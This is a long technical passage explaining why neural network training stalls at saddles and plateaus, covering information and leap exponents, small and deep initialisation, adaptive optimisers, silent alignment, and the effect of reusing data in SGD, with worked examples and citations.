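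Suppose v tanh(w·x) is the best fit a single unit can achieve. A two-unit network computes the same function if both units have input weights w and their output weights v₁ and v₂ add up to v. Every such choice of v₁ and v₂ is a stationary point of the larger network's loss, so a single stationary point of the small network becomes a line of them in the larger one.

Maleknia and Sato cite a 2021 theorem by Şimşek and co-workers. By this theorem, a stationary point of a network with q units, none of them redundant, reappears in a wider network with p units as several separate flat sets of dimension p − q. If the original point is a strict saddle, so are all its copies. The narrower network's stationary points therefore persist as multiple copies in the wider one, where a minimum can become a saddle.

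This kind of plateau can occur even with a single input, as in Fukumizu and Amari's model with two tanh units. Input dimension matters when random starting weights determine how different the units are, as in the committee machine.

Training can't reach a singular region exactly in finite time if the units start out different. But if two units start with identical input and output weights, they stay identical throughout training, and the network behaves like a smaller one.

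### A target learned in two stages

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a more common activation function than the S-shaped one, and two of them are enough to produce a second stall. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, studied the target

y = ReLU(w*₁·x) + ReLU(w*₂·x)

and a learner of the same form, trained on the population loss from small starting weights. Take the two target vectors to be perpendicular and of length 1. Let z₁ be the projection of x onto their bisector and z₂ its projection onto the direction of w*₁ − w*₂. These are independent standard Gaussians, and the Hermite expansion of the target begins

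y = 0.80 + 0.71 z₁ + 0.28 h₂(z₁) + 0.28 h₂(z₂) + …

The direction of z₁ appears in a linear term, so it pulls on the weights even at a random start. The direction of z₂ has no linear term because exchanging the two target units turns z₂ into −z₂ and leaves y unchanged. It first appears in a degree-two term, where its pull is proportional to its overlap with the weights.

During training, both units first turn towards the bisector and grow until each has length 0.76, where the network is at a saddle. The loss there is 0.09, down from 0.66 for a network that outputs zero. The units then separate, and each converges to one of the target vectors.

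The separation depends on the squared loss. Li, Wu and colleagues prove that if the loss contained only the correlation between the labels and the predictions, it would be lowest when units of length 1 all pointed along the bisector. The squared loss also penalizes overlap between two units' outputs, which drives the units apart once they are large enough.

At the saddle, the loss curves down along d − 1 of the 2d directions in weight space, curves up along d and is flat along only one. The steepest downhill direction splits the units along w*₁ − w*₂, with a growth rate of 0.60. The other d − 2 downhill directions split them outside the target's plane, at half that rate, and a network that follows one of those moves towards another saddle. The useful split starts small, since it is only one component among d, so it has to outgrow the others.

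Li, Wu and colleagues proved that the time until the units separate depends mainly on the logarithm of the initial split. Their theorem requires, among other conditions, that the starting weights be small enough and that the two units begin on opposite sides of the bisector. Random starts meet the sign conditions with constant probability. If each starting weight is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the time is approximately ½ ln d plus a constant that depends on σ.

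The experiments testing this used random starts and σ = 10⁻⁴, averaging over five runs at each value of d. The separation time grew roughly linearly with log d for every angle tested between the target vectors, while the time from separation to the solution stayed nearly the same. The theorem requires σ to shrink faster than 1/d, so a fixed σ no longer meets this condition once d is large enough.

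### Staircases and leaps

For a target with several hidden directions, the information exponent of the first direction doesn't determine the whole training time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz introduced the leap exponent in 2023 to describe what happens after the first direction is found. The target is a function of projections z₁, z₂ and so on, which are added one at a time. The leap to a new projection is the lowest degree of any Hermite term that contains it, counting only factors in projections the learner hasn't already found. The leap exponent is the largest leap when the projections are added in the order that makes it smallest. For the two ReLU units the leaps are 1 and 2, so the leap exponent is 2, although a single ReLU has information exponent 1.

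Suppose the learner has already found z₁, and let m₂ be the overlap between one of its units and the direction of z₂. If the activation function has the necessary Hermite terms, the pull on m₂ is as follows.

| Target | Leap to z₂ | Pull on m₂ | Time to find z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ | 1 | constant | order 1 |
| z₁ + z₂² − 1 | 2 | proportional to m₂ | order log d |
| z₁ + z₂³ − 3z₂ | 3 | proportional to m₂² | order √d |

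The first target shows why the order matters. On its own, z₁z₂ has no linear term. At a random start it pulls on m₂ in proportion to the unit's overlap with the direction of z₁, which is about 1/√d. Once the learner has found z₁, the strength of this pull no longer depends on d. A target such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ is called a staircase because each term adds one new projection to those before it. Every leap is 1, so the learner can learn it without a plateau that lengthens with d. The last term alone, z₁z₂z₃, has leap exponent 3.

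A leap of 2 or more creates a saddle that training has to escape. Training then moves from one saddle to the next, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and the largest leap determines how the longest plateau grows with d. On the exponential-time function of Du and colleagues, each saddle shrinks the component needed to leave the next, so the delays multiply. In the two-ReLU target, the useful split also shrinks relative to the units' length as the units grow towards the saddle. If the starting weights have length s, it shrinks by a factor of about s^0.4, which adds only about 0.7 ln(1/s) to the time until the units separate.

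### Networks with many units and many targets

Random starting weights of ordinary size complicate this picture because they give a wide network a sizeable output from the first step, and the units interact through that output. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning still happens in stages when the target is a sum of identical even functions, such as the absolute value, each applied to one of p* perpendicular projections of the input. Here p* grows like a power of log d. The network has at least d³ units and trains on slightly more than d³ examples with a modified form of gradient descent.

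The loss falls in three steps. Ignoring logarithms, the network fits the average label in a time of order 1/p*, the quadratic part in a time of order 1, and the remaining terms in a time of order p*. The quadratic part determines the subspace that contains the target directions, but the directions themselves can be identified only from the terms of degree four and higher. A run of ordinary gradient descent with d = 100, 20 target directions, 250 units and 50,000 examples went through the same stages.

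The last stage becomes far harder when the number of target units is close to the input dimension d. The target units span most or all of the input space, so knowing the subspace gives almost no information about any one of them. Each learner unit still has an overlap of about 1/√d with each target unit, even after the network has learned the linear and quadratic parts.

Zhou, Barbier and Goldt analysed online SGD with p learner units and p target units, where p is proportional to the input dimension d. Learning the linear part of the target takes on the order of d examples, and learning the quadratic part, if the activation function has one, takes on the order of d². Specialisation, in which individual learner units align with individual target units, depends on r, the lowest degree of at least 3 in the activation function's Hermite expansion, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. At this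 stage, each unit faces the same problem as a single unit with information exponent r, which starts beside a degenerate saddle, so the number of examples needed grows as a power of d instead of d log d.

Their estimate starts from the largest of the p overlaps, which is of order √(log p / p), so the luckiest unit matters here too. At a fixed step size and without gradient noise, specialisation takes about

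p^(1 + r/2) / (log p)^((r − 2)/2)

examples, or p³/log p for ReLU. If the step size has to shrink to control the noise, the estimate rises to p^r/(log p)^(r − 2), or p⁴/(log p)² for ReLU. A single unit with the same exponent needs about d^(r − 1), one power fewer, because it doesn't have to pick out its target from p others using only their combined output. The luck of having many units reduces these counts only by powers of log p.

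Both estimates approximate the overlaps as Gaussian until specialisation begins. In simulations with r from 3 to 6 and a fixed step size of 0.1, networks of up to 560 units and 560 inputs specialised at the rate of the smaller estimate. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt attribute this to what they call quadratic shielding, in which the parts of the target that the network has already learned reduce the noise in the gradients. They estimate that shielding speeds up specialisation by a constant that depends on the activation function, so the larger estimate could still apply to bigger networks.

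## Do small starting weights and depth cause the same kind of stall?

A network can also stall because its weights start too small. When all the weights of a network with two or more layers are zero, the gradient is also zero, so small random weights start close to a stationary point. This happens at any input dimension. Near zero, the size of the weights follows almost the same equation as the overlap near the equator, but training only has to make the weights larger, whereas near the equator it has to find a direction.

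### The saddle at zero weights

The gradient with respect to a weight contains two factors: the activation that enters the weight, and the effect of the weight's output on the network's output. At least one of them passes through another layer, so the gradient is zero when that layer's weights are zero. Kumar and Haupt (2025) explain in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* that the gradient is zero at zero weights whenever multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c² or a higher power of c. A network of L ReLU layers without constant terms multiplies it by cᴸ, where L is now the number of layers, not the loss. The squared unit in phase retrieval multiplies it by c², so its loss also has a stationary point at w = 0.

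With two weights a and b, an input of variance 1 and a target of 1 for their product, half the squared error is ½(1 − ab)². Its Hessian at zero has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so zero is a strict saddle, and the loss falls when a and b grow with the same sign. With three or more weights, the lowest-order term that contains them is the product of all of them, so the Hessian at zero vanishes and the saddle is degenerate. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difference for linear networks, which have no activation functions, at any width. In ReLU networks zero is still a stationary point, but the kink in the activation function rules out the usual polynomial approximation of the loss there, according to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025).

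How small the starting weights must be to cause a stall depends on the network's width. Jacot and colleagues drew the weights of linear networks with p units per hidden layer from a Gaussian with variance p⁻ᵞ. As p grows, the starting point gets closer to a saddle if γ is above 1 and to a global minimum if γ is below 1. In their runs with four layers, wider networks had longer plateaus when γ was above 1. When γ was 1, the plateaus were equally long at widths 100 and 1000. When γ was below 1, the loss of the wide networks fell steadily from the start.

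### A chain of equal weights

The simplest deep network is a chain that multiplies a single input by L weights in turn. Suppose the input has variance 1 and the label equals the input, so the product of the weights has to reach 1. If all the weights start at ε, they have equal gradients and stay equal. Their common value a follows

da/dt = aᴸ⁻¹(1 − aᴸ), starting from a = ε.

For L = 1 there is no delay. For L = 2, a grows exponentially at first and needs a time of about ln(1/ε) to approach 1. For larger L, 1/aᴸ⁻² falls at the constant rate L − 2 while a is small, which gives a delay of about

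ε⁻⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾ / (L − 2).

| Layers | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

The loss barely changes until just before the escape. With four layers and ε = 0.01, the weights have grown tenfold by time 4,950, but the network's output is only 0.0001 times its input and the loss has fallen by 0.02%. The rest of the growth takes about 50 units of time.

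Near zero, this equation is the overlap equation dm/dt = k mᵏ⁻¹(1 − m²) without the factor k. L replaces k, and ε replaces the starting overlap 1/√d, which is 0.01 at d = 10,000. To account for the missing factor, we can multiply the overlap equation's escape times for k = 2, 3 and 4 by k. This gives 4.6, 100 and 5,000, the same as the middle column.

### Where the likeness ends

We can choose a larger ε without knowing anything about w*. Doubling the length of w doesn't change its direction, so choosing a larger starting overlap requires some knowledge of w*.

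Gradient noise also differs between the chain and phase retrieval. In the chain, the gradient from one example is aᴸ⁻¹(aᴸx − y)x, so small weights shrink the useful part of the gradient and the noise by the same factor. Larger steps can therefore make up for small gradients without more data. In phase retrieval, only the useful part starts out tiny. Larger steps magnify the noise as well, so the learner still has to average over many examples.

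But a constant step size can't take advantage of this. At the solution, the loss of the chain has curvature L, so gradient descent is stable there only if η is below 2/L. The step size has to be large while the weights are near zero and small later.

The sign of the starting weights also matters less. A chain of three equal weights that starts at −ε moves slowly towards zero and never passes it, as a negative overlap does for k = 3. But this only happens when the weights are exactly equal. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps the differences between the squared weights constant, so if one weight starts closer to zero than the other two, it reaches zero while they are still non-zero. It then changes sign, and the product becomes positive.

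Both delays can occur in the same network. Take a linear network with d inputs, one hidden unit and d outputs, and a target that maps one input direction to one output direction with strength 1. If the unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors are random and have length ε, their components along the right directions start at about ε/√d and grow like eᵗ. The time to reach 1 is about

ln(√d/ε) = ln(1/ε) + ½ ln d.

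For ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, each term contributes 4.6.

### Only the small layers count

Real networks have activation functions and many units per layer, and not all their layers need to start small. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, analysed networks whose first r layers start at scale ε and whose other layers start at ordinary scale. The network has a single output and a smooth activation function that is zero at zero and increases there, such as tanh. Let Γ be the length of the average of yx, which measures how strongly the label correlates with the input. With squared error and very small steps, the escape time grows as

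- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- ε⁻⁽ʳ⁻²⁾/Γ for r of 3 or more.

The total depth affects only the constant in front. The chain shows why. If κ is the product of the weights that start at ordinary size, each small weight follows

da/dt = κ(Γ − κaʳ)aʳ⁻¹.

The gradient of a small weight is small because the other r − 1 small weights are factors in it, while the ordinary weights only multiply it by κ. With κ = Γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a ten-layer chain escapes at a time of about 4.6 if two of its weights are small, and about 10¹⁵ if all ten are.

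In a linear or ReLU network trained with very small steps, the difference between the squared sizes of two neighbouring layers stays constant, so layers that start equally small grow together. Rawal and DeWeese derived that for other activation functions σ, this difference drifts at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a unit. For tanh this is about −2z³/3, which is less than a millionth in size at z = 0.01. The small layers therefore still grow together until the network escapes, and the whole network behaves much like the chain.

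The law requires Γ to be positive, which for a single-index model with Gaussian inputs means an information exponent of 1. The theorem therefore covers only targets that don't cause a search phase. For these targets, the label pulls the first layer towards the target direction with the same strength however poorly the two are aligned, so starting nearly perpendicular does little harm. In phase retrieval, x and −x have the same label, so yx averages to zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Rawal and DeWeese expect any escape in such cases to happen on a different timescale.

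They tested the law for r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted the unknown constant at the smallest ε, and the escape times it predicted at the other values of ε agreed closely with the measured ones. They also used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs as inputs, with both constructed targets and targets based on the class labels. A constant fitted on one MNIST condition predicted the escape times for the other conditions on both datasets. The predictions also held for full-batch gradient descent and for SGD with small batches.

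Γ matters because contributions from different hidden directions can cancel. When the target had several hidden directions, predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8% on average, while three measures that ignored the angles between the directions were off by 38% to 49%. The theory covers only the first escape. The first r layers were small by design in these tests, so the results don't show how often ordinary training starts this way.

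### Very deep networks with ordinary weights

Depth can cause a plateau even if the starting weights aren't small. A chain of 20 weights that all start at 0.5 has a delay of about 2¹⁸/18, or 14,600. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reviews a proof that the training time of one-unit-wide linear networks grows exponentially with depth.

The usual remedy was to choose the variance of the starting weights so that signals keep their average strength from layer to layer. With p units per layer, the variance is 1/p in linear networks (Xavier initialisation) and 2/p in ReLU networks (He initialisation). *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods* (Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues, 2021) showed that this isn't enough in a network much deeper than it is wide.

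If the weights in a chain are random numbers between −√3 and √3, they have variance 1, and the average squared product of the weights is 1 at any depth. But the size of a typical product shrinks like (√3/e)ᴸ, or about 0.64ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. At 64 layers, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Extremely rare, very large products keep the average squared product at 1. In wider networks, the width has to grow in proportion to the depth to keep the typical signal close to the average one. In a linear network with p units per layer and Gaussian weights of variance 1/p, the average fourth power of the signal's length grows like (1 + 2/p)ᴸ. Over 128 layers, it grows by a factor of about 2,300 with 32 units per layer, but only about 7 with 128 units.

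The curvature vanishes along with the gradient. In the chain, the gradient and the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian shrink by a factor of about 0.64 per layer, and the diagonal entries shrink by the square of that. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is therefore tiny compared with the largest eigenvalue. So the Hessian must have both positive and negative eigenvalues, and training starts on a nearly flat saddle. Orvieto and colleagues argue that small gradients alone don't explain why SGD fails, because SGD can still make quick progress near a saddle with enough negative curvature.

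They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing, using 128 ReLU layers of 32 units and He initialisation. They chose the best of eleven learning rates for each optimizer and averaged over ten random starts. SGD stayed on the plateau, but RMSprop, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately, trained the network from the same kind of start. With 128 units per layer, SGD also trained the network.

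### Why adaptive methods escape

RMSprop divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of its recent squares. In the chain, the gradient grows as the weights leave zero and the running average lags behind it, so the ratio is at least 1. The weights therefore move at a speed of at least 1 at any depth. They go from 0.01 to 1 in a time of at most about 1, or about a thousand steps with a step size of 0.001, while gradient descent on four layers takes a time of 5,000. Adding random noise to gradient descent also sped up the escape in Orvieto and colleagues' tests on the chain, but RMSprop was faster by orders of magnitude.

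*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) gives a more general explanation using sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. Sign descent behaves much like Adam, an adaptive optimizer. For networks in which each output coordinate is a separate chain, the paper proves that sign descent escapes the saddle faster than gradient descent, which would need unrealistically large learning rates to escape as quickly. When trained networks were fine-tuned with a small learning rate, Adam left the saddle but SGD didn't.

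Scaling up the gradient helps with the stall at zero weights, where the whole gradient is small. In phase retrieval, only a tiny fraction of the gradient points towards w*, and scaling doesn't change that fraction.

### Residual connections and normalisation

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. This gives the gradient a path around the layer's weights, so that part of the gradient isn't multiplied by them, as *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains. In the chain, each factor a becomes 1 + a. At a = 0 the output equals the input. If the target is twice the input, every weight starts moving at speed 1, whatever the depth.

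In practice, a skip connection usually spans two or three layers. A block of two weights contributes a factor 1 + ab, and a = b = 0 is still a stationary point because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other. But each block escapes separately, so the delay is at most about ln(1/ε) regardless of the number of blocks. With three layers per block, the delay is about 1/ε.

Batch normalisation rescales the signals in each unit to variance 1 over a batch of examples. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights by ε, its output stays the same and the gradient with respect to those weights becomes 1/ε times as large. Small weights therefore don't weaken the signal or cause a stall.

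Orvieto and colleagues found that ResNets, a family of image networks that uses both components, need both to keep gradients stable. Removing only one made the gradients explode, and removing both made them vanish with depth, even with twice as many channels or larger filters. RMSprop could still train a 500-layer version with neither component on CIFAR-10, but the network heavily overfitted its training data.

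### Silent alignment

When small starting weights cause a plateau, the network may learn the right directions before the loss falls. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) named this silent alignment.

The simplest case is a two-layer linear network with several outputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, training depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. This matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength σ, called its singular value. While the weights are small, their components along a pair grow in proportion to e^(σt). Suppose there are two pairs with strengths 2 and 1, and all components start at 10⁻⁴. At time 3, the components along the stronger pair are 20 times as large as those along the weaker one, but the loss has fallen by only 0.13%. The network learns the stronger pair at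 about time 4.6 and the weaker one at about time 9.2.

The time the directions take to separate doesn't depend on the starting size ε, but the time until the loss falls grows like ln(1/ε). In phase retrieval, the overlap also grows while the loss is nearly flat, but the loss falls as soon as the overlap is large, so the direction is never fully learned during the plateau.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) analyzes the case where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow in proportion and the target has many directions. As ε goes to zero, the directions still align within a time that doesn't depend on ε, while the loss stays at its starting value. At a later time t, the network has learned the pairs with strengths above about ln(1/ε)/t. In a small network, the loss therefore falls in steps, with a saddle at each step. In the high-dimensional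 limit, the strengths lie so close together that the steps merge, and the loss falls smoothly after the first plateau.

The speed of the alignment depends on the hidden layer's width. If the layer is wide enough to represent every direction in the target, the remaining misalignment shrinks exponentially. If it is too narrow, the network can learn only some of the directions, and because some have almost equal strength, the misalignment shrinks only like 1/t. The proof assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, that one layer starts at zero, and that the other starts as a small random matrix with perpendicular columns. Simulations with d = 500 closely matched the theory.

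Deeper networks also align early. Kumar and Haupt describe their earlier theorems on L-layer networks with homogeneous activations such as the ReLU. Weights that start at size ε stay about that small for a time proportional to ε⁻⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾, and during that time they either settle into a fixed direction or shrink towards zero. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) shows that in linear networks with three or more layers, the right classifier can emerge while the output is still tiny and the loss hasn't changed. A classifier picks the largest output whatever its scale, so its accuracy can change while the loss stays flat.

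Alignment doesn't always finish before the loss falls. In the 2021 experiments, ReLU networks showed silent alignment when the inputs had about the same variance in every direction. When the variances differed strongly, the networks were still changing direction while the loss fell.

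## Does using the same data more than once shorten the stall?

Online SGD, which uses each example only once, needs on the order of 10⁸ examples to learn z³ − 3z at d = 10,000. Practical training usually passes over the same data many times, and three papers from 2024 showed that repeating the data once can reduce this number to roughly 10⁴. Phase retrieval does not benefit from this effect. Reusing data can reduce the number of examples it needs by at most a factor of log d, and only if training reuses the same data for many more than two steps.

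### A second step on the same example

Take a single unit with output σ(w·x) and the correlation loss −yσ(w·x), which is the part of the squared error that involves the label. Write v for w·x. One step on the example (x, y) adds ηyσ′(v)x to the weights. This hardly changes the overlap with w*, but it changes the unit's output on this particular x a great deal, because x has squared length of about d. The new projection is

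v + ηyσ′(v)|x|² ≈ v + cyσ′(v), with c = ηd.

With a step size of order 1/d, a gradient step on one example shifts that example's projection by an amount of order 1 that depends on its label. The same step shifts the projection of any other example by only about 1/√d.

A second step on the same example therefore moves the weights along x in proportion to

yσ′(v + cyσ′(v)) = yσ′(v) + c y²σ′(v)σ″(v) + ½c² y³σ′(v)²σ‴(v) + …

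Online SGD has only the first term on the right. The other terms contain y², y³ and higher powers, as if the label were squared or cubed, although the data and loss are unchanged. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the first step stores information about the label along the direction of x, and the second step uses this information non-linearly.

### The generative exponent

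Changing the labels can lower the information exponent, which is the degree of the first non-zero average. The table lists these averages for y = z³ − 3z.

| Label | Average with z | Average with z² − 1 | Average with z³ − 3z | Information exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| y² | 0 | 36 | 0 | 2 |
| y³ | 324 | 0 | 3,348 | 1 |

The two decisive entries need only the even moments of a standard Gaussian, which are 1, 3, 15, 105 and 945 for the powers 2 to 10. Multiplying out gives

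y²(z² − 1) = z⁸ − 7z⁶ + 15z⁴ − 9z², with average 105 − 105 + 45 − 9 = 36,

y³z = z¹⁰ − 9z⁸ + 27z⁶ − 27z⁴, with average 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) introduced the generative exponent, the smallest k for which the average of hₖ(z) over all inputs with the same label is non-zero for some labels. They proved that it equals the smallest information exponent that transforming the labels can produce, as long as the transformed labels have finite variance.

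The generative exponent of z³ − 3z is 1 because large labels reveal the direction of w*. The function stays between −2 and 2 when z does, so a label above 2 can only come from an input with z above 2. Inputs with labels above 2 therefore lie on the same side as w*, and their average points towards it. The average of yz over all inputs is still zero, because the many small labels, which have the opposite sign to z when z is between 0 and √3, exactly cancel the few large ones.

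The generative exponent is never larger than the information exponent, and it can be much smaller. If the label is z times independent Gaussian noise, the label's average is zero for every z, so the information exponent is infinite. Squaring the label turns the problem into a noisy version of phase retrieval, with exponent 2. But for some targets, no transformation of the label lowers the exponent to 2. Damian and colleagues constructed smooth functions with a generative exponent of any chosen size.

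Suppose the learner also uses σ(v) = v³ − 3v, so the expansion stops after the y³ term. At overlap zero, the terms with y and y² have no component along w* on average. The y³ term has a component of size 3c² × 324 × 18 = 17,496c², where 18 is the average of σ′(v)². For c = 0.01 this is about 1.7. Online SGD at d = 10,000 starts with a pull of 18m² = 0.0018, about a thousand times weaker, and at d = 1,000,000 its pull is a hundred times weaker still. The pull from the y³ term doesn't depend on d, but it comes with extra noise because y³ is occasionally very large, so the ratio of the pulls doesn't directly determine how many examples the second step saves.

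Label noise increases the number of examples needed to use higher powers of the label. If we add Gaussian noise of variance Δ to the label, the average of y³z remains 324, but the variance of y³ grows like 15Δ³ when Δ is large. The number of examples needed to detect the pull then grows like Δ³, whereas it grows like Δ for a pull that uses y itself. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong noise can open a large gap between the number of examples that suffice in principle and the number that efficient algorithms need, even where the generative exponent looks favourable.

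### What two passes achieve

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) gave the first result on repeated data, for full-batch training with a fixed number α of examples per dimension. When the loss is an average over n examples, one step shifts the projection of each training example by (η/n)·d·yσ′(v) = (η/α)·yσ′(v). With a constant step size, this shift is again of order 1, though it shrinks as α grows and the training set comes to resemble unlimited data.

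Dandi and colleagues call this shift hidden progress, because the weights may overlap with w* no more after the first step than before it. They proved that two steps on the same batch of order d examples are enough for weak recovery if some polynomial in the label correlates with the projection z. They also simulated a single ReLU unit learning the target z³ − 3z, with d = 5000 and 15,000 examples per step. The overlap rose at the second step when the unit reused the same batch, but the unit learned nothing when every step used a fresh batch of the same size.

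Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues showed that large batches aren't necessary. Their algorithm takes one example at a time, computes a trial step, evaluates the gradient on the same example at the trial weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Optimisers such as the extragradient method already work this way. In simulations, they compared their algorithm with online SGD on four targets.

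| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Examples with online SGD | Examples used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 1 | 1 | d | d |
| z² − 1 | 2 | 2 | d log d | d log d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d log d |

For generative exponent 2, what they proved is slightly weaker, with log² d in place of log d.

Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, extended the result from weak recovery to a small error on new data. They proved that for any polynomial target, some power of the label has information exponent 1, or 2 if the polynomial is even. A two-layer network can therefore learn every polynomial of one projection with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. For targets with a generative exponent k* of 3 or more, which can't be polynomials, the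 count is d^(k* − 1), the formula for online SGD with the generative exponent in place of the information exponent.

Their proof needs a modified form of SGD. The useful term may be a high power of c, so shrinking the step size can weaken it faster than the loss of overlap from rescaling, which falls only as c². The algorithm therefore moves only a small fraction ξ of the way from the old weights to the new ones, which multiplies the useful term by ξ and the rescaling loss by ξ². The units also have specially chosen polynomial activation functions. Reusing data also helped in an experiment without these changes, in which Lee, Oko and colleagues trained 1,024 ReLU units on z³ − 3z with step size 1/d. Full-batch training for 16,384 steps reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while online SGD with batches of eight didn't reach weak recovery even with on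 the order of d² examples.

### The first step has to be large enough

The terms with y² and y³ carry factors of c and c², so they become negligible if the first step is small. Tsiolis and colleagues worked out how small, using different sizes for the two steps on each example, η for the first and γ for the second. For z³ − 3z, the number of examples by their formula is the smaller of d² and d/c², up to logarithmic factors, where c = ηd and γ is chosen optimally. The result assumes that the learner's activation function has the required Hermite terms.

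| c = ηd | Examples at d = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ |
| 0.1 | 10⁶ |
| 0.01 or less | 10⁸ |

The gain therefore disappears once c falls to 1/√d. Below that, SGD uses every example twice but needs as many as online SGD does.

This could explain why reusing data hasn't led to better proven bounds for full-batch training with infinitely small steps. Such training reuses every example throughout, yet the best proven bounds on the number of examples it needs still depend on the information exponent. Dandi and colleagues nevertheless expect it to benefit from hidden progress. The two views are compatible, because many small steps on a fixed training set can add up to a large shift, whereas in the setting of Tsiolis and colleagues each example is used for only two steps.

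Tsiolis and colleagues also found a way to get y² without a second step on the first-layer weights. Let the unit's output be aσ(w·x), with a trainable output weight a. Training first updates a on the example, which changes it to a + ηyσ(v). It then uses the updated value in the step for w, so the weights move along x in proportion to

y(a + ηyσ(v))σ′(v) = ayσ′(v) + ηy²σ(v)σ′(v).

The square of the label appears because the updated output weight already contains the label once. Each example still contributes to two updates, one per layer. Since a is a single number, nothing multiplies its change by d, so η takes the place of c here. The number of examples needed for z³ − 3z is again the smaller of d² and d/η². The output weight therefore needs a step size of order 1, far larger than the first layer's. In simulations at d = 50, the required number of examples stayed constant until η passed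 a threshold, then fell like 1/η².

With two layers, this method produces only the square of the label. The square is enough to lower the exponent to 2 for z³ − 3z, but other targets need a higher power. A sparsely connected network with D layers, updated from the output layer inwards, produces powers up to the D-th, which can lower the exponent further.

### Why phase retrieval gains nothing

If the target is even, x and −x have the same label after any transformation, so the average of T(y)z is zero for every function T. No transformation can bring the exponent below 2, so the exponent of phase retrieval, which is already 2, cannot fall. An even target with a higher exponent does benefit. For y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, the average of y²(z² − 1) is 192, so squaring the label reduces the exponent from 4 to 2. Learning this target then takes about d log d examples, as phase retrieval does.

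Dandi and colleagues proved that gradient descent can't achieve weak recovery for an even target in any fixed number of full-batch steps on order d examples. Each step can multiply the overlap by at most a constant, so a fixed number of steps leaves it at order 1/√d. This doesn't rule out success when the number of steps grows like log d.

The same kind of symmetry appears with several hidden directions. The target z₁z₂z₃ keeps its value if we flip the signs of any two of its factors, so no transformation of the label gives any of the three directions a constant pull. Squaring the label gives each direction a degree-two signal, since the average of z₁²z₂²z₃²(z₁² − 1) is 2. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues found that SGD with repeated examples learns all three directions in about d log d steps, while online SGD needs about d².

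The closely related target sign(z₁z₂z₃) remains hard. It takes only the values 1 and −1, so every function of the label has the form A + By, and transforming the label gives no new information. Adding a term that makes one of the directions easier to find helps. In simulations on z₁⁴ − 6z₁² + 3 + sign(z₁z₂z₃), training with repeated examples found z₁ in about d log d steps, then used it to find the other two directions in about the same number of additional steps. Online SGD can't do this because both terms are hard for it.

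### Many passes over the same data

Kovačević and colleagues point out that two steps on the same example amount to one online step with a different loss. The gain in the two-step results therefore comes from changing the loss, and online SGD could get it without reusing data. They asked whether repeating the data many times brings a separate gain in phase retrieval, where the two-step mechanism fails.

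Suppose the learner minimises the correlation loss over a fixed training set with its weights on the sphere and very small steps. With squared units, the gradient is −Aw, where A is the matrix

A = (2/n) Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.

Training repeatedly multiplies the weights by A and rescales them. This is power iteration, which converges to the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. With unlimited data, that eigenvector is w*, its eigenvalue is 6, and all the other eigenvalues are 2.

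With limited data, a single example with a large label can pull power iteration away from w*. An example with label yᵢ adds 2yᵢ|xᵢ|²/n, or about 2yᵢ/α, to the curvature in its own direction. At d = 10,000 and α = 5, there are 50,000 examples, and the largest label is typically about 18. That example adds about 7, which is more than the curvature of 6 along w*, so power iteration moves toward xᵢ instead. The largest label grows like 2 ln n, so α has to grow like log d to keep that example's contribution small.

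Kovačević and colleagues proved that the final overlap tends to zero whenever the number of examples n grows more slowly than d log d, where d is the dimension. In their simulations, the number of examples per dimension needed to reach a given overlap grew in proportion to log d. In this setting, full-batch training has no advantage over online SGD.

### Cutting off the large labels

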